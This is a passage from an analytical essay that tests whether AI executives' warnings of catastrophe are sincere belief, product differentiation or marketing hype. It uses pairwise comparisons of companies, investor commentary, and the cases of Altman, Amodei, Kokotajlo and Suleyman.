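Merging only the three labs that warn, and leaving the other six companies separate, would raise the evidence against the broad version to about 69 to 1. The links among those three labs are much better documented than any reason for Meta and Nvidia to take the same position, so 2.3 to 1 probably understates the evidence. But a tester should decide how to group the companies before looking at which ones warn, because the grouping affects the result more than most of the codings do.

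### If rivals gain by sounding different

Lovely's argument assumes that if fear sold AI, every company would sell fear. One could object that competitors seldom do well by all making the same pitch. Volvo built its reputation on safety, while other carmakers sold speed or luxury. In this form of the niche version, marketing would make companies' messages differ. Anthropic sells caution, Meta sells optimism, and Mistral sells control to businesses that distrust the American labs. Mensch's remark about his competitors' negligence fits this well, since he also pointed out that Mistral gives customers systems for monitoring their agents.

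Some advertising fits too. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so the industry does not usually advertise with fear. Anthropic came closer in July 2026, when it released a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it as a hint at extinction.

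It is less clear whether this pays. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, who said that attention to the danger is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Existential risk could also make AI a necessary expense rather than an optional one, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. But that would benefit every AI company, so it supports the broad version, which fits the table worst. An S&P analyst told Peck that the end of civilisation doesn't really come up in meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the talk could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company.

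Airlines seem to have learned the opposite of Singh's lesson. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that a company that states a fear about itself does worse than one that says nothing.

Unlike the earlier-beliefs explanation, product differentiation predicts that companies competing for the same customers will differ more often on whether they warn of catastrophe than companies that don't compete. In the table, 15 of the 25 pairs of a stand-alone lab and another type of company differ (60%), as do six of the ten pairs of labs (also 60%). None of the ten pairs of other companies differ, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete in cloud computing and Google and Meta compete in advertising. Competing labs therefore differ no more often than companies in different businesses, and the other competitors differ less often.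 This is a rough check because the pairs overlap, but it doesn't support the prediction.

Codes this broad can hide smaller differences. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon warns of catastrophe, but the two cloud rivals gave customers different advice. In October Nadella proposed an "emergency brake" for AI models. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said the next month that safety can't rely on such a brake and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

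The contrast should be sharpest between Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete most directly. It was sharp in April 2026, when Altman mocked Anthropic's marketing with his joke about the bomb shelter. By September, he agreed with Amodei about slowing down, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) treated this as unusual. Musk agreed too, although he had been fighting OpenAI for years and, according to OpenAI, had left after failing to get full control of it. The three agreed even though they had good commercial reasons to sound different.

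Companies also copy rivals' brands when those brands work, and a defender of differentiation could point to this. But if marketing predicts both contrast and imitation, neither one can count against the theory. To test it, its defenders would need to say beforehand when they expect a company to copy its rivals and when they expect it to stand apart.

The marketing explanation also predicts that people will sound less alarmed when no customers are listening, while sincere belief predicts that they won't. On 29 September, Huang and other executives privately asked Amodei why he spoke in such extreme terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report that 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026) relays in Chinese. Some people familiar with the conversation said he answered that it was important to tell the public the truth about what models can do and not to play down the risks. This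 is weak evidence, because he would have been very unlikely to admit to a marketing tactic in front of his competitors.

Lovely's reporting for Obsolete is slightly better evidence. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant", said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". But the employee is anonymous and works in the industry.

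Former employees no longer have the company's brand to promote. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. The warnings we hear aren't a fair sample of former employees' views, because people who leave quietly and unworried don't make the news. But differentiation gives Kokotajlo no reason to warn of catastrophe.

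### Belief and volume

The belief and business explanations are compatible. Leaders could sincerely hold their views about the danger while business interests determine how loudly they express them. This is close to Lovely's view that investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on the founders as their companies grew.

A mixed account fits several cases that are hard to explain more simply. Altman was worried in 2015, optimistic by late 2023 and worried again in 2026. During the optimistic period, OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Huxiu. Hinton said more about extinction after he left Google. Pichai, who is responsible for the whole company, speaks more mildly than his colleague Hassabis.

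Business interests can also determine what a worried leader does. In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, he proposed releasing a language model that people could run on their own computers. He said this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

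Colleagues at the same lab can disagree about how much weight to give the danger. In 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might avoid a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of labs. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. OpenAI's business model can't explain the difference between Amodei and Brockman, because both worked there. Amodei later left to found a company where his view could determine the public message.

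A mixed account is probably closer to the truth than any single explanation in the table, but it is much easier to fit to the facts, because a tester can attribute any warning to belief and any silence to business. Dividing ten companies by both belief and business also leaves only two or three in each group.

But if the mixed account is right and business affects only how loudly leaders state their views, a leader who was on record as unworried shouldn't start warning just because warnings have become good for business. The hype hypothesis predicts that some will. None of the ten chief executives in the table is known to have made that change, although half of them have no clear early record to compare. Suleyman comes closest among the other executives, but his fear of losing control grew most after he left a stand-alone lab for Microsoft, where he had less to gain from warning.
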